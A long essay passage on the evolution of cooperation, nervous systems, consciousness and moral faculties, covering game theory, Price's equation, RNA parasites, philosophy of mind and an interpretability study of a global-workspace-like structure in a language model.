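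Tit-for-tat is vulnerable even if nobody makes mistakes. In a population that plays only tit-for-tat, a mutant that always cooperates scores the same as everyone else, so its numbers can grow by chance. With δ at 0.9, a rare defector gets 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else gets 30. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, defectors can invade.

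Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every pure strategy has this kind of problem. A pure strategy is one that never chooses at random, and an evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, does better than any rare mutant. When a pure strategy plays against itself, many sequences of moves never occur. A mutant could respond differently to one of those sequences, and selection wouldn't act on the difference. A third strategy might then produce that sequence and do well because of how the mutant responds.

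*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that populations should cycle between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the strategies are. Populations can escape defection through a mutant that defects first and then copies its partner. This mutant can become common by chance because it behaves like everyone else in a population of defectors. Ordinary tit-for-tat can then invade, because the mutant responds to its first cooperative move by cooperating.

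The exception is when every move has some chance of going wrong. Every sequence of moves will then sometimes occur, so selection can act on every difference between strategies. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be stable in this case if it is the best response to itself after any possible history. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, since always defecting also meets the condition.

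Cooperation may not need to be perfectly stable if it lasts long enough and recovers quickly. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated a game in which a player who helped gave up nearly as much as the other player gained. Small populations kept losing cooperation as reciprocators became too lenient. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between about 0.5% and 5%, populations cooperated nearly all the time. Mutation slowed the drift towards leniency by keeping the reciprocators varied, and it soon produced new reciprocators if defection took over.

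This result is encouraging, but it depends on games that go on forever and on mutants that choose a new strategy at random. A mutation rate of 1% for a single behaviour would be very high for genes, but it seems more realistic for people, who can try new behaviours and copy those who do well.

### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a simple strategy can force a partner to accept an unfair share. For decades, most researchers had assumed this was impossible. In one such strategy, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. In a long game, whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three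 times as much as the partner's does.

If an extortioner's partner always defects, both get about 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, the partner gets about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. A partner who cares only about points should therefore cooperate, even though most of the gain goes to the extortioner.

Extortion does badly once it is common, because two players who use it will sooner or later both defect and then never cooperate again. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in large evolving populations. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, extortion can still help cooperation get started, because it gives an extortioner's partners a reason to cooperate.

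People also resist extortion when doing so lowers their own score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous player. The extortioners beat every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous players did. Volunteers facing extortioners refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extortioners' even more. They seem to have cared about fairness, which the model leaves out, as well as points.

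### Selection between groups

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe with many members who were ready to help each other would defeat most other tribes. But a selfish member of such a tribe would benefit from the victory without taking the risks, and so might leave more children than the others. Whether helping spreads depends on which effect is larger.

In the early 1970s George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation that separates the two. For groups of equal size whose members have offspring exactly like themselves, it says

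w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)].

On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the share of cooperators over one generation, and w̄ is the average number of offspring. In the first term on the right, W is a group's average number of offspring and Z is its share of cooperators. The covariance is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators have more offspring on average. In the second term, w is an individual's number of offspring, and z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. This term measures how cooperators' numbers of offspring compare with those of defectors in their own group, averaged over all the groups. It is negative if helping leaves cooperators with fewer offspring than the defectors in their group.

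Suppose two groups have ten members each. Group A has eight cooperators, group B has two, and the rest are defectors. Without help, each member would have one offspring. Each cooperator gives up one offspring but adds five to its group, shared equally among all ten members, itself included. In group A, defectors then have five offspring each and cooperators have four. In group B, defectors have two and cooperators have one.

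The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% in A and from 20% to 11% in B. But A produces 42 offspring and B only 18, so the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50% (10 out of 20) to about 57% (34 out of 60). In Price's equation, the difference between the groups contributes 0.36 and the differences within them contribute −0.16. Dividing the total, 0.20, by the average of three offspring gives a rise of about 7 percentage points.

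This can't continue if the groups stay separate, because defectors will eventually take over both. Individuals have to mix and form new groups, some with many more cooperators than others. If A had six cooperators and B had four, cooperators would fall from 50% to 43% overall in one generation.

### Are kin selection and group selection the same?

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for these groups. In the original example, the average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators, counting itself, and the average defector's group is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, can serve as relatedness, r, since it measures how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to share a group with cooperators. With b = 5 and c = 1, rb is 1.8, which is greater than c, so cooperation should spread. With six and four cooperators, r is only 0.04 and rb is 0.2, so cooperation should decline.

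Many biologists conclude that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process. On this view, kinship is the most common way that cooperators end up together. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory, arguing that Hamilton's rule holds only under restrictive assumptions. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the theory.

Much of the dispute depends on what b and c mean. In the example, each act of helping has a fixed cost and a fixed benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, so there is no single c. Defenders of the rule can average costs and benefits over the current population, which makes the rule always correct. But these averages can change as cooperation spreads, so they may not predict what happens later. Critics usually want b and c to describe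 the behaviour itself, and under that definition the rule can fail.

The equivalence shows that both methods add up the offspring correctly. Groups may still be important as causes, and counting offspring by relatedness may not always be the clearest way to explain what happened.

### RNA and its parasites

Cooperation is also one possible solution to Eigen's paradox, since several short RNAs could share the information that would be hard to preserve in a single long one. In the 1970s Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed arranging them in a circle, which they called a hypercycle. If RNA A helps to copy B, B helps to copy C, and C helps to copy A, none of them can drive out the others without losing the help it depends on.

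A hypercycle is vulnerable to a mutant of B that is easier for A to copy but no longer helps C. The mutant would spread at the expense of ordinary B, and then C, A and finally the mutant itself would decline. A mutant that helped C more than usual would have no such advantage, because the extra help would return through C and A to all kinds of B equally. Selection in a well-mixed solution therefore favours parasites, just as it favours defectors among players who meet at random.

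Spiegelman's test-tube experiments show how quickly RNA can stop contributing to the copying it depends on. After 74 transfers to fresh solution in a 1967 experiment, viral RNA had lost 83% of its length, including the instructions for making the copying enzyme. It could still be copied because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Outside the laboratory, such a strand would need other strands to make the enzyme.

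Dividing the solution into droplets can keep parasites under control. Droplets without parasites produce much more than droplets full of them, so the droplets act like groups A and B. Shigeyoshi Matsumura and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in 2016. Without droplets, short parasites displaced a working ribozyme. When the team repeatedly put the RNA in droplets, kept those in which the ribozyme still worked and mixed their contents again, the ribozyme survived. The droplets didn't have to grow or divide like cells, but the experimenters selected them and a protein enzyme copied the RNA.

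RNAs can also persist alongside their parasites instead of being destroyed by them. In 2022 Ryo Mizuuchi and colleagues reported a long experiment in droplets, starting with a single RNA that carried the instructions for its own copying enzyme. It diversified into three lineages that could make the enzyme and two parasites that couldn't. The five populations fluctuated widely at first and then became steadier, and one lineage helped to copy all the others. The team supplied the machinery for making proteins, so the experiment isn't a model of the first replicators.

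### From genes to organisms

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the term "major transitions" for changes such as the joining of separate genes into chromosomes and the evolution of animals from single-celled organisms. In many of them, things that had reproduced independently became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4* notes that all the major transitions involved new forms of cooperation. Each also required something to limit cheating among the parts.

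One solution for genes was to join together on a chromosome. A gene on a chromosome is usually copied once each time the others are, so it can't gain by copying itself faster. In animals that reproduce sexually, each of a parent's two versions of a gene normally has an equal chance of reaching the offspring. A few genes get around these limits. One set in mice can reach more than 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are often sterile or die before birth. Other stretches of DNA copy themselves into new places on the chromosomes, and their remains make up nearly half of the human genome.

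Complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. If an animal inherited mitochondria from both parents, the two kinds could compete to multiply inside its cells, and the winner might be worse at producing energy. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from the mother, which prevents much of this competition.

Animal bodies limit cheating mainly by growing from a single cell. Apart from new mutations, all the cells have the same genes, so their relatedness, r, is 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection then favours any sacrifice by a cell that adds more to the body's reproduction than it takes from the cell's own. A skin cell that leaves no descendants outside the body still helps egg or sperm cells pass on the same genes. Cancer begins when mutations make some cells multiply at the body's expense. Many damaged cells destroy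 themselves, and the immune system kills others. Most cancers that escape these defences die with the body, but Tasmanian devils can pass a facial cancer to each other by biting.

Honeybee workers police each other. They can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her average relatedness to other workers' sons is only about 0.15 if the queen has mated equally with ten males. Workers therefore gain by preventing each other from reproducing, and they eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. These controls are all imperfect, but each keeps cheating rare enough for the whole to function.

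### Lucretius and tit-for-tat

Campbell (2002), in *Lucretius 5.1011-27*, uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to solve two puzzles in Lucretius's account of the first human pacts. Lucretius has neighbours tell each other that it is right to pity the weak, as if fairness existed before any agreement, although Epicurus denied that justice exists in itself. Lucretius also says that the pacts saved humans from extinction, although humans had survived without pacts before.

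Campbell describes a simulation in which three kinds of player repeatedly eat together at a restaurant. Defectors never pay for anyone else, Suckers always do, and the rest play tit-for-tat. Defectors do well until they have eliminated most of the Suckers. They then do badly against tit-for-tat players and each other, and nearly disappear. The Suckers recover until there are almost as many of them as tit-for-tat players.

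He then suggests that the weak in Lucretius are Suckers, because they can't defect when others defect against them. A tit-for-tat player gets as much from a Sucker as from another tit-for-tat player, so it has a selfish reason to leave Suckers alone. On this reading, "it is right to pity the weak" is a prediction that sparing them will work out best for everyone. This fits Epicurus quite well, since he thought a pact's usefulness made it just.

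Campbell argues that the ability to cooperate was the one advantage that kept humans alive, as strength was for lions, and that humans would have died out if they had kept living selfishly, because selfishness was such an inefficient way to survive.

The biggest problem with this solution is that a baby, unlike a Sucker, can't give anything in return. Tit-for-tat players benefit from a Sucker because it pays for dinner every time, not just because it doesn't retaliate. If tit-for-tat treated a failure to give as a defection, it would help a baby once and then stop. Campbell's comparison might work for a weak adult who can still gather food, but Lucretius mentions children and describes how helpless they are at birth.

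The comparison doesn't give people a reason to spare real Suckers. Campbell says that a tit-for-tat player that defected against them would lose much of its livelihood. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets 5 points a round by exploiting a Sucker and 3 by cooperating with one. Exploitation might eventually leave fewer Suckers for everyone, but the exploiter shares that loss with the whole population and keeps the extra 2 points for itself. Tit-for-tat players spare Suckers only because their rule never leads them to defect first.

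Campbell also relies on tit-for-tat being evolutionarily stable, which Boyd and Lorberbaum had disputed fifteen years earlier. If δ were 0.9, defectors could invade the population he describes, which has nearly equal numbers of Suckers and tit-for-tat players. The repeated game doesn't help with Glaucon's ring, either, because a tit-for-tat player can't respond to a defection it never detects.

The inefficiency of selfishness doesn't explain extinction very well. Selection removes a strategy when its rivals do better, but Lucretius doesn't say that the first humans had cooperative rivals. Players who all defect still get 1 point each, and whether that is enough to live on depends on their surroundings. Campbell could say that fire and family life had made people too soft to survive alone. That would explain why they now needed pacts, but then the softening would have put them in danger, not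 the inefficiency.

Kinship and reciprocity together explain the care of infants better than Campbell's Suckers do. Parents have a reason to feed their own children even if the children never repay them, because their relatedness (r) is 1/2. Parents can also protect their neighbours' children in return for the neighbours protecting theirs.

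## Can selection explain minds, including conscious experience?

An animal's many cells have to act together, because a worm can't reach food if its front half crawls towards it while its back half crawls away. Selection can explain fairly well how animals came to sense their surroundings, coordinate their bodies and learn. But claim 4, that selection produced minds, also covers conscious experience. A good explanation of a worm's behaviour might not explain why the worm has conscious experiences, if it has any.

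### From bacteria to brains

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food without any nerves. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot, and sets off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare conditions at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present with the last few seconds. Food molecules that attach to its receptors weaken an internal signal that makes it tumble. A slower reaction then adjusts the receptors until the signal returns to normal. While food is increasing, this adjustment lags behind, so the bacterium swims for longer before tumbling. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds when heading towards food and 1 second when heading away, it gains 30 micrometres and loses 20, so it drifts towards the food even though each new direction is random.

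This behaviour, called chemotaxis, requires only a few seconds of memory and a built-in preference. Selection would favour even a slow drift towards food, because a cell that finds more sugar divides sooner. But because the preference is inherited, a bacterium would keep swimming towards a sugar that came with a poison it had no receptor for.

According to *Revisiting nerve nets*, animals descend from single cells or small colonies in which the same cells handled sensing, control and movement. In a larger body, the cell that detects food may be far from the cells that have to move. Evolution could solve this problem using parts that already existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes neurons as cells assembled from such parts, including electrical channels that predate animals.

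*The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems* (Jékely, 2021) explores the possibility that cells first coordinated by releasing peptides, small molecules that drift to other cells. This works only over short distances, because drifting time grows with the square of the distance. At a plausible rate for a small peptide, spreading 10 micrometres takes about half a second, a millimetre over an hour, and a centimetre nearly six days. A signal in a slow nerve, travelling at half a metre a second, covers a centimetre in a fiftieth of a second. In Jékely's scenario, signalling cells in growing bodies developed long projections and began to connect directly.

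Nerves use a lot of energy, and sponges live without them, so their benefits must have outweighed the energy they used. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* connects their origin with the evolution of specialised cells for sensing and moving. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* raises the possibility that nerves evolved separately in comb jellies, transparent sea animals that split from other animals very early. A second origin would suggest that the evolution of nerves wasn't a rare accident.

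A simple net of nerves can make a whole jellyfish contract at once. A brain can also combine information from several senses and choose one action when an animal is, for example, both hungry and in danger. These abilities would have been especially useful once animals began hunting each other.

### Open-ended learning

Selection can take hundreds of generations to change inherited behaviour, whereas a rat can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal. But the rat has to eat the bad meal first, so inherited reactions work better against dangers that are always the same or that kill at the first mistake.

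The simplest useful kind of learning is associative. An animal may learn that one event predicts another, as when a buzzer comes before food, or that an action has a result, as when pressing a lever produces food. Sea slugs can do some of this. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think a much more flexible form, which they call unlimited associative learning, marks the point by which animals had become conscious.

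Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features of unlimited associative learning. The animal can learn about a combination of stimuli, such as black-and-yellow coloring, a buzz and a certain smell. The combination can be completely new to it. It can chain associations, so if a tone predicts food and a light predicts the tone, the light becomes attractive too. It can connect two events separated by a gap in time. It can also quickly revise what something is worth. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for a food will press it less after that food has made it sick elsewhere.

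"Unlimited" means only that no animal could run out of things to learn. If objects vary in ten ways, with five possible values for each, there are nearly ten million combinations. An animal that learned one a minute without sleeping would need more than 18 years to learn them all. The five features are also most useful together, since recognising a new predator doesn't help much if the animal can't connect it with the sound that came a few seconds earlier.

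### Does learning mark the start of experience?

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from Tibor Gánti, who looked for a single ability that would show that something was alive, without waiting for an agreed definition of life. They start with eight capacities that, they think, most researchers would accept as enough for consciousness when a living animal has all of them. The animal

- makes information available throughout the brain,
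- perceives whole objects as well as their features,
- attends to some things and ignores others,
- represents the world and its own body,
- holds information together over time,
- evaluates things as good or bad,
- acts through a body, and
- distinguishes itself from everything else.

They then argue that unlimited associative learning needs all eight. For example, an animal must bring together information from different senses to learn about a new combination of colour and smell, and it must tell its own movements from movements in the world around it to learn what its actions do.

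On the evidence so far, they conjecture that most vertebrates have this kind of learning, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. Sea slugs and roundworms probably don't. If this is right, consciousness may have evolved three times, and in vertebrates it evolved no later than the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. But researchers have mostly tested the five features separately. Birch and colleagues admit that a bee might learn about smells through one mechanism and sights through another, with neither flexible enough to qualify.

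*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, points out that people can learn to fear things they haven't consciously perceived. This challenges the link between learning and experience, but it doesn't refute the proposal, which requires all five features and not just some learning. There is also evidence for one of the features. According to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an animal or person can learn an association unconsciously if the two events overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. The link to experience is hard to test in animals such as bees, because researchers usually establish whether a person was conscious of something by asking.

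*Designing Brains for Pain* rejects any inference from complex learning to feeling. It discusses an experiment in which electric shocks taught octopuses not to attack a red ball, though they still approached white ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka count this as evidence for the kind of learning they describe. But researchers who studied the circuits involved found that the results fit a simple model in which signals flow only from input to output. The experiment didn't test all five features, so octopuses may still have them, but it shows that a simple mechanism can produce learning that looks sophisticated.

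Birch and colleagues also accept that a machine might one day learn in this open-ended way without most of the eight capacities. They reply that such a machine would exist only because conscious animals had built it, so the marker still works for animals that evolved. This is a fair defence of using the marker to date the origin of consciousness, but it makes the marker useless for deciding whether a machine is conscious.

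The proposal also doesn't explain why an animal with the eight capacities feels anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that the processes behind these capacities constitute experience, as certain chemical reactions constitute life. That may be true, but experiments on learning can't establish it. Someone who thinks all eight could occur without feeling will interpret the same experiments as evidence about behaviour only.

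### The hard problem

The hard problem of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why any of the brain's activity is accompanied by conscious experience. His "easy problems" are to explain how brains tell things apart, direct attention, control actions and report their own states. These may take a very long time to solve, but scientists know what kind of explanation they are looking for.

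Selection by itself does little to explain conscious experience. Suppose two lizards react identically in every situation, but only one of them feels anything. Both would leave the same number of offspring, so selection couldn't favour the one that feels. Anyone who thinks feeling evolved has to connect it with processes that affect behaviour.

Functionalists draw the closest connection between conscious experience and what it does. They think a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury produces and that makes an animal withdraw, protect the wound and avoid the same thing in future. If they are right, a lizard that feels nothing cannot have the same internal organisation as one that feels, although such a lizard may be easy to imagine. Critics reply that this definition leaves out how pain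 feels.

Illusionists partly agree with the critics. They accept that no physical process could have the private, indescribable quality people attribute to their experiences, and conclude that nothing has it. They think experiences seem to have this quality because brains represent their own activity in a simplified way. The obvious objection is that if someone seems to themselves to be in agony, something already feels terrible. Illusionists answer that this "seeming" is a judgement the brain makes about itself. That is very hard to believe while in pain, but if it's true, the hard problem becomes an easy one, which is to explain why brains make that judgement.

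Biological naturalists think only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. Panpsychists think experience existed before life began. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, made one of the best-known arguments for this view.

### Strawson and brute emergence

In *Realistic Monism* (2006), Strawson assumes that experience is real and that everything real is physical. Brains are therefore physical things that have experiences, and they consist of the same basic particles as tables. He then argues that emergence always has to make sense in terms of the parts. No water molecule is liquid, but water flows because its molecules slide past each other. If a property emerged without any basis in the parts, its emergence would be "brute", and Strawson thinks every such case would amount to a miracle.

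His last premise is that nothing about particles with no experience at all could account for experience. It follows that at least some basic particles involve experience. He thinks all of them probably do, because it would be odd for nature to contain two such different kinds of particle. If this argument is right, Lucretius was wrong to think that animals that feel could be made entirely of atoms that don't.

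Chalmers's view of strong emergence provides one reply, which is that emergence can be brute without being miraculous if basic laws connect brain states with experiences. Physics also rests on laws that nobody can derive from anything deeper. Strawson could answer that the laws of physics connect similar things, such as charges and movements, whereas these would connect movements with feelings. That difference makes such laws surprising, but it does not make them impossible.

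A functionalist would reject the last premise. Nobody can yet see how unfeeling particles could account for feeling, but Broad's mistake about chemistry shows that this may change. Strawson can use Chalmers's objection that consciousness is a different case. That objection is a reason to expect the failure to last, but it doesn't prove that it will.

Strawson's panpsychism also has trouble with his rule against brute emergence. Panpsychists still have to explain how tiny experiences combine into one mind, which is called the combination problem. If nothing about those experiences explains why they combine, panpsychism relies on brute emergence too.

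### Nagel's case against the standard account

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel applied a similar argument to evolution in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). His case about consciousness has four main premises:

1. Conscious experience is real, and physical science leaves it out, because it describes the world from no particular point of view.
2. Conscious animals are products of evolution, and experience is an essential part of what they are.
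3. An explanation of how they evolved must therefore say why they are conscious, as well as why they behave as they do.
4. The world is intelligible, so an explanation that makes consciousness a fluke or a brute fact is not good enough.

Nagel concludes that physics, random mutation and selection can't fully explain minds, and that nature must contain further principles. He is an atheist and doesn't want to invoke a designer, so he suggests that there may be natural laws with a direction, which make the development of conscious life more likely than physics alone would.

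Functionalists deny premise 1. They think it's unsurprising that reading about a bat's brain doesn't give anyone a bat's experiences, just as reading everything about swimming doesn't make anyone wet. This doesn't show that the description omits a fact. Premise 2 is less controversial, although illusionists would ask what "experience" means.

Premise 3 may mistakenly require one theory to answer two questions. Selection could explain why animals with certain brains exist, while a separate theory explains why those brains produce experience. Biologists already rely on other sciences in this way. For example, they use selection to explain why birds have light bones, but rely on physics to explain gravity.

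Premise 4 is more a reasonable hope than a known fact. Physicists can't say why a radioactive atom decays at one moment instead of another, and according to the usual interpretation of quantum theory there is no reason. An event can also have a good explanation and still have been unlikely, as when a strong favourite loses.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't support laws with a direction. Laws of the kind Chalmers proposes would link certain brains with experience without changing how evolution works. Nagel would object that evolution would still have produced those brains by luck. But the steps from chemotaxis to learning make this look less like luck, because each step was useful before the next existed.

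### Do pleasure and pain have effects?

If Chalmers's laws exist, it's unclear whether feelings do anything. The brain's physical processes would apparently be enough to move the body, and experience would be an extra product. The Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted this and compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without helping it.

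In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James used evolution to argue against the view that feelings have no effect on behaviour. He noted that pleasures mostly go with things that benefit an animal and pains with things that harm it. This makes sense if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed burning itself wouldn't last long. If feelings do nothing, an animal could feel delight in a fire, still pull away, and survive just as well, so there would be no reason why burns hurt and breathing doesn't. James concluded that feelings must have effects.

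The match between feeling and benefit is quite good, and many of the exceptions support James's argument. Carbon monoxide can kill people without hurting them, and a fatal dose of radiation can be painless when it is received, but few of our ancestors can have died from either. James mentioned drunkenness, which is pleasant but harmful, and replied that such exceptions involve experiences that are not vital or not universal.

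Feelings could still match what helps or harms an animal without having any effects. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out that polar bears have heavy coats although the weight is no use to them. Selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. Similarly, selection might have favoured a brain state that makes animals avoid harm, and a law of nature might make that brain state painful.

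If feelings had no effects and each were paired separately with a harm or benefit, it would be a remarkable coincidence for every harm to feel unpleasant and every benefit pleasant. With 20 kinds of harm and benefit, and an even chance for each, the odds against a perfect match would be about a million to one. But a single law could make every state of avoidance unpleasant and every state of attraction pleasant. James could still ask why the law isn't the other way round, but that is only one coincidence, and on the same assumption its chance is one in two. His argument still favours feelings that have effects, though by much less than it first appears.

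It also doesn't show which theory of such feelings is right. A functionalist can say that pain has effects because pain is the state that makes the animal pull away, while a dualist can say that a non-physical feeling moves the brain. No experiment has decided between these views, because nobody knows how to remove a feeling while leaving the brain process in place. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but many of these cases don't directly support James, because the nerves that should carry the warning don't work and so the signal is missing as well as the feeling.

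Jablonka and Ginsburg go further than James and argue that consciousness created a new category of selection, which they call mental selection. When animals choose mates or prey according to what they perceive and feel, their choices shape the bodies and displays of other animals. But an unfeeling animal that made the same choices would have the same effect on its prey, so the argument works only for someone who already accepts that such choices require consciousness.

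### Can evolved minds trust their beliefs?

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and Christian, argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that people who accept both naturalism and evolution have no good reason to trust their own minds. Selection depends on what animals do, and false beliefs can produce useful behaviour. He imagines an early human called Paul who would love to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he decides that this tiger is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for a better one, so he survives as well as somebody who fears tigers.

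Plantinga concludes that if our minds came from unguided evolution, the probability that they are reliable is low, or at least nobody can say that it is high. He argues that someone who realises this should stop trusting the beliefs those minds produce, including naturalism and evolution, so accepting both gives a reason to doubt them. In a later book he illustrates the probability with 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true. The chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10^-58.

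The main reply is that an animal's beliefs come from eyes, memories and habits of inference that it uses in thousands of situations, and that it combines each belief with many different desires. Paul's mistake keeps him safe only because it happens to cancel out his strange wish. If his daughter wandered up to the tiger and he wanted her to live, he would leave her there, because he thinks the tiger is harmless. An animal that can change how much it values things, like the rat with the lever, especially needs to be right about what leads to what, because an error that suits one goal will usually fail when the goal changes.

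By this argument, selection favours accuracy only where mistakes do serious harm. A rabbit that runs from every rustle may be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still do better than one that waits to be sure, since running takes little energy and being caught is fatal. True beliefs about atoms presumably gave our ancestors no advantage either. People reached those beliefs by building instruments, making predictions and correcting each other. Plantinga can rightly object that they used their evolved minds to do it, but nobody could check whether human minds are reliable without using one, including people who believe God designed them. It's less clear that this reply works for moral beliefs, since it's harder to say what an animal would gain from getting those right.

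### Living chemistry or organisation?

If functionalists are right, the processes that selection produced could in principle occur in something that isn't alive. The usual argument is a thought experiment in which a woman's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. She would behave normally throughout. It seems unlikely that a single replacement could end her experience, and strange to suppose that it faded away while she went on talking about it. So she would apparently still be conscious with a brain made entirely of silicon.

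The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience does depend on living cells, it would change as they disappeared, and the woman might not notice.

Seth also objects that the replacements may be impossible to make. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. Even chemotaxis in bacteria may be inseparable from their metabolism. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, engineers separate the program from the machine, so the same program can run on different hardware.

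These facts are good reasons to doubt that anyone could copy a brain in silicon, but they don't show that being alive matters in itself. If nitric oxide matters because of what it does to other cells, a functionalist can include it in the brain's organisation, which would make functionalism very demanding about detail.

Seth's positive argument tries to connect experience with life. He thinks perception is the brain's best guess about what causes the signals it receives. Some of these guesses are about the body, and their main purpose is to keep things like temperature and blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are experiences of this kind, which would explain why they feel good or bad. The work of staying alive extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts, unlike a car factory, which doesn't make itself.

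This is a promising explanation of why so much of our experience is about hunger, fear and pain. It's weaker as an argument that only living things have experiences. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner notes that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. An engineer could build a robot that predicts its own battery level, keeps it within limits and replaces its worn parts. Seth could reply that the robot isn't made of cells that rebuild themselves, but he would need to explain why that matters for feeling.

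Seth also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a computer that simulates a storm doesn't get wet. One reply in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add. Both comparisons are correct, so the dispute is over whether experience is more like rain or more like addition.

### Workspace-like structure in language models

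Dehaene and Naccache give a functionalist answer based on global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and largely separately. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning. They think this is all there is to being conscious of something, and that the hard problem will fade away as scientists explain the details. Jablonka and Ginsburg believe unlimited associative learning needs a very similar structure, so on the workspace theory, selection could have produced consciousness simply because flexible learning was useful.

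The theory also implies that something without cells could have a workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a workspace in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how small changes to these numbers affect the chance that the model will produce that word, immediately or later on, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This identified internal patterns that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, whether or not it ever does.

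These patterns were also involved in reasoning. When the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in turn. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the patterns left most basic abilities intact but impaired performance on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache see a close parallel between these results and the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people.

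A brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers once for each piece of text. The model also has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some of the functions are alike and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain why such a structure can't settle the question. The evidence supports access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It leaves open whether there is something it is like to have that information, unless access and experience are the same thing. Dehaene and Naccache think they are, but the experiment doesn't test this, because it would have given the same results even if the model felt nothing.

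Butlin and colleagues also see a problem with applying the theory beyond the animals it was based on. Researchers developed it mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, whose brains were alive in both. Someone who had only compared lamps that were on with lamps that were off, all of them plugged in, might conclude that a lamp needs only a switch in the right position. Similarly, consciousness could also require living cells, a body to regulate, or senses that monitor that body. These comparisons can't rule this out, because all of those conditions are present in both states. Butlin and colleagues therefore think the finding makes consciousness in language models only modestly more likely, and they remain very uncertain about it.

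## How did humans come to have moral faculties?

A creature can learn, plan and feel pain without ever feeling guilty, so claim 5, that selection produced moral faculties, needs its own explanation. Darwin gave the first detailed one in *The Descent of Man*. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably develop a conscience once its intellect was about as powerful as a human's.

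### Darwin's explanation of conscience

Darwin thought conscience began with instincts that make animals enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help each other. In his account, these instincts grew out of the affection between parents and young, and selection strengthened them because animals that liked company escaped dangers that killed solitary animals.

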